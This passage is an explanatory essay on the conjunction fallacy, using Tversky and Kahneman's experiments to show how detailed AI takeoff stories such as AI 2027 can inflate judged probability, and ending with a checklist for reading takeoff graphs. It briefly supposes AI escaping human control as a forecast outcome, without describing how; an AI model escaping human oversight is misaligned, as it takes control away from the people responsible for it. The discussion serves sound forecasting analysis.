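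But people often judge a more detailed description to be more probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment about an imaginary woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second description, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy.

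Critics have suggested that some students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That doesn't explain another experiment, in which each person saw only one version. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. They asked another group for the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

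The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it, and a takeoff story can do the same. Someone who gives a low chance to "AI escapes human control by 2030" might give a higher chance to a version in which a spy steals the model, a race begins and a company skips its safety tests.

The experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Perhaps the forecasters who were asked only about the suspension hadn't thought of any way it could happen, and their estimate was too low. A story can improve a forecast by reminding people of a route they had missed. They should then raise their estimate for the general outcome and give the particular story a lower probability than the outcome.

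Lifland has said something similar about *AI 2027*, in which the AI has a particular goal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalled that the authors had thought this goal had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. An AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any specific goal they chose would have been unlikely.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25 per cent did when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. A reader of a takeoff story could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many involve AI escaping human control, then how many of those also involve a spy stealing the model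 first.

An improbable detail doesn't always discredit the rest of a scenario. Pethokoukis (2026) proposed in *Superintelligence soon*, which discusses *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, that if a key premise of an AI scenario is plainly absurd, readers can treat the whole scenario as absurd. This rule is sensible when everything else depends on that premise. But *AI 2027* was wrong about China's companies and still right about coding, because automating code didn't depend on what China did.

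### Reading a takeoff graph or story

These questions are useful for any new example:

1. Is the author showing a possibility or claiming that it is likely? Urban's 90-minute jump may get people thinking about fast takeoffs, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.
2. Which marks did somebody measure? If you cover the school-age labels on Aschenbrenner's chart, the estimates of computing power stay exactly where they were.
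3. Could the scale itself be bending the curve? El Louadi cites a fall in yearly gains on the MMLU exam, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, as a sign of diminishing returns. By then models were running out of valid questions to get right.
4. Does the picture match the calculation? The caption of the public *AI 2027* graph gave 15 per cent as the amount by which each doubling got easier, while the model used 10.
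5. Does the curve fit the past? When titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. One of its authors had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3 to 30 per cent.
6. What other curves fit the same data? titotal drew six, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring awkward points, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.
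7. What is the date for, and what does it assume? The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would not prove them wrong.
8. How much of the story has to happen for the conclusion to hold? AI could escape human control without a spy, a race or a company called OpenBrain.
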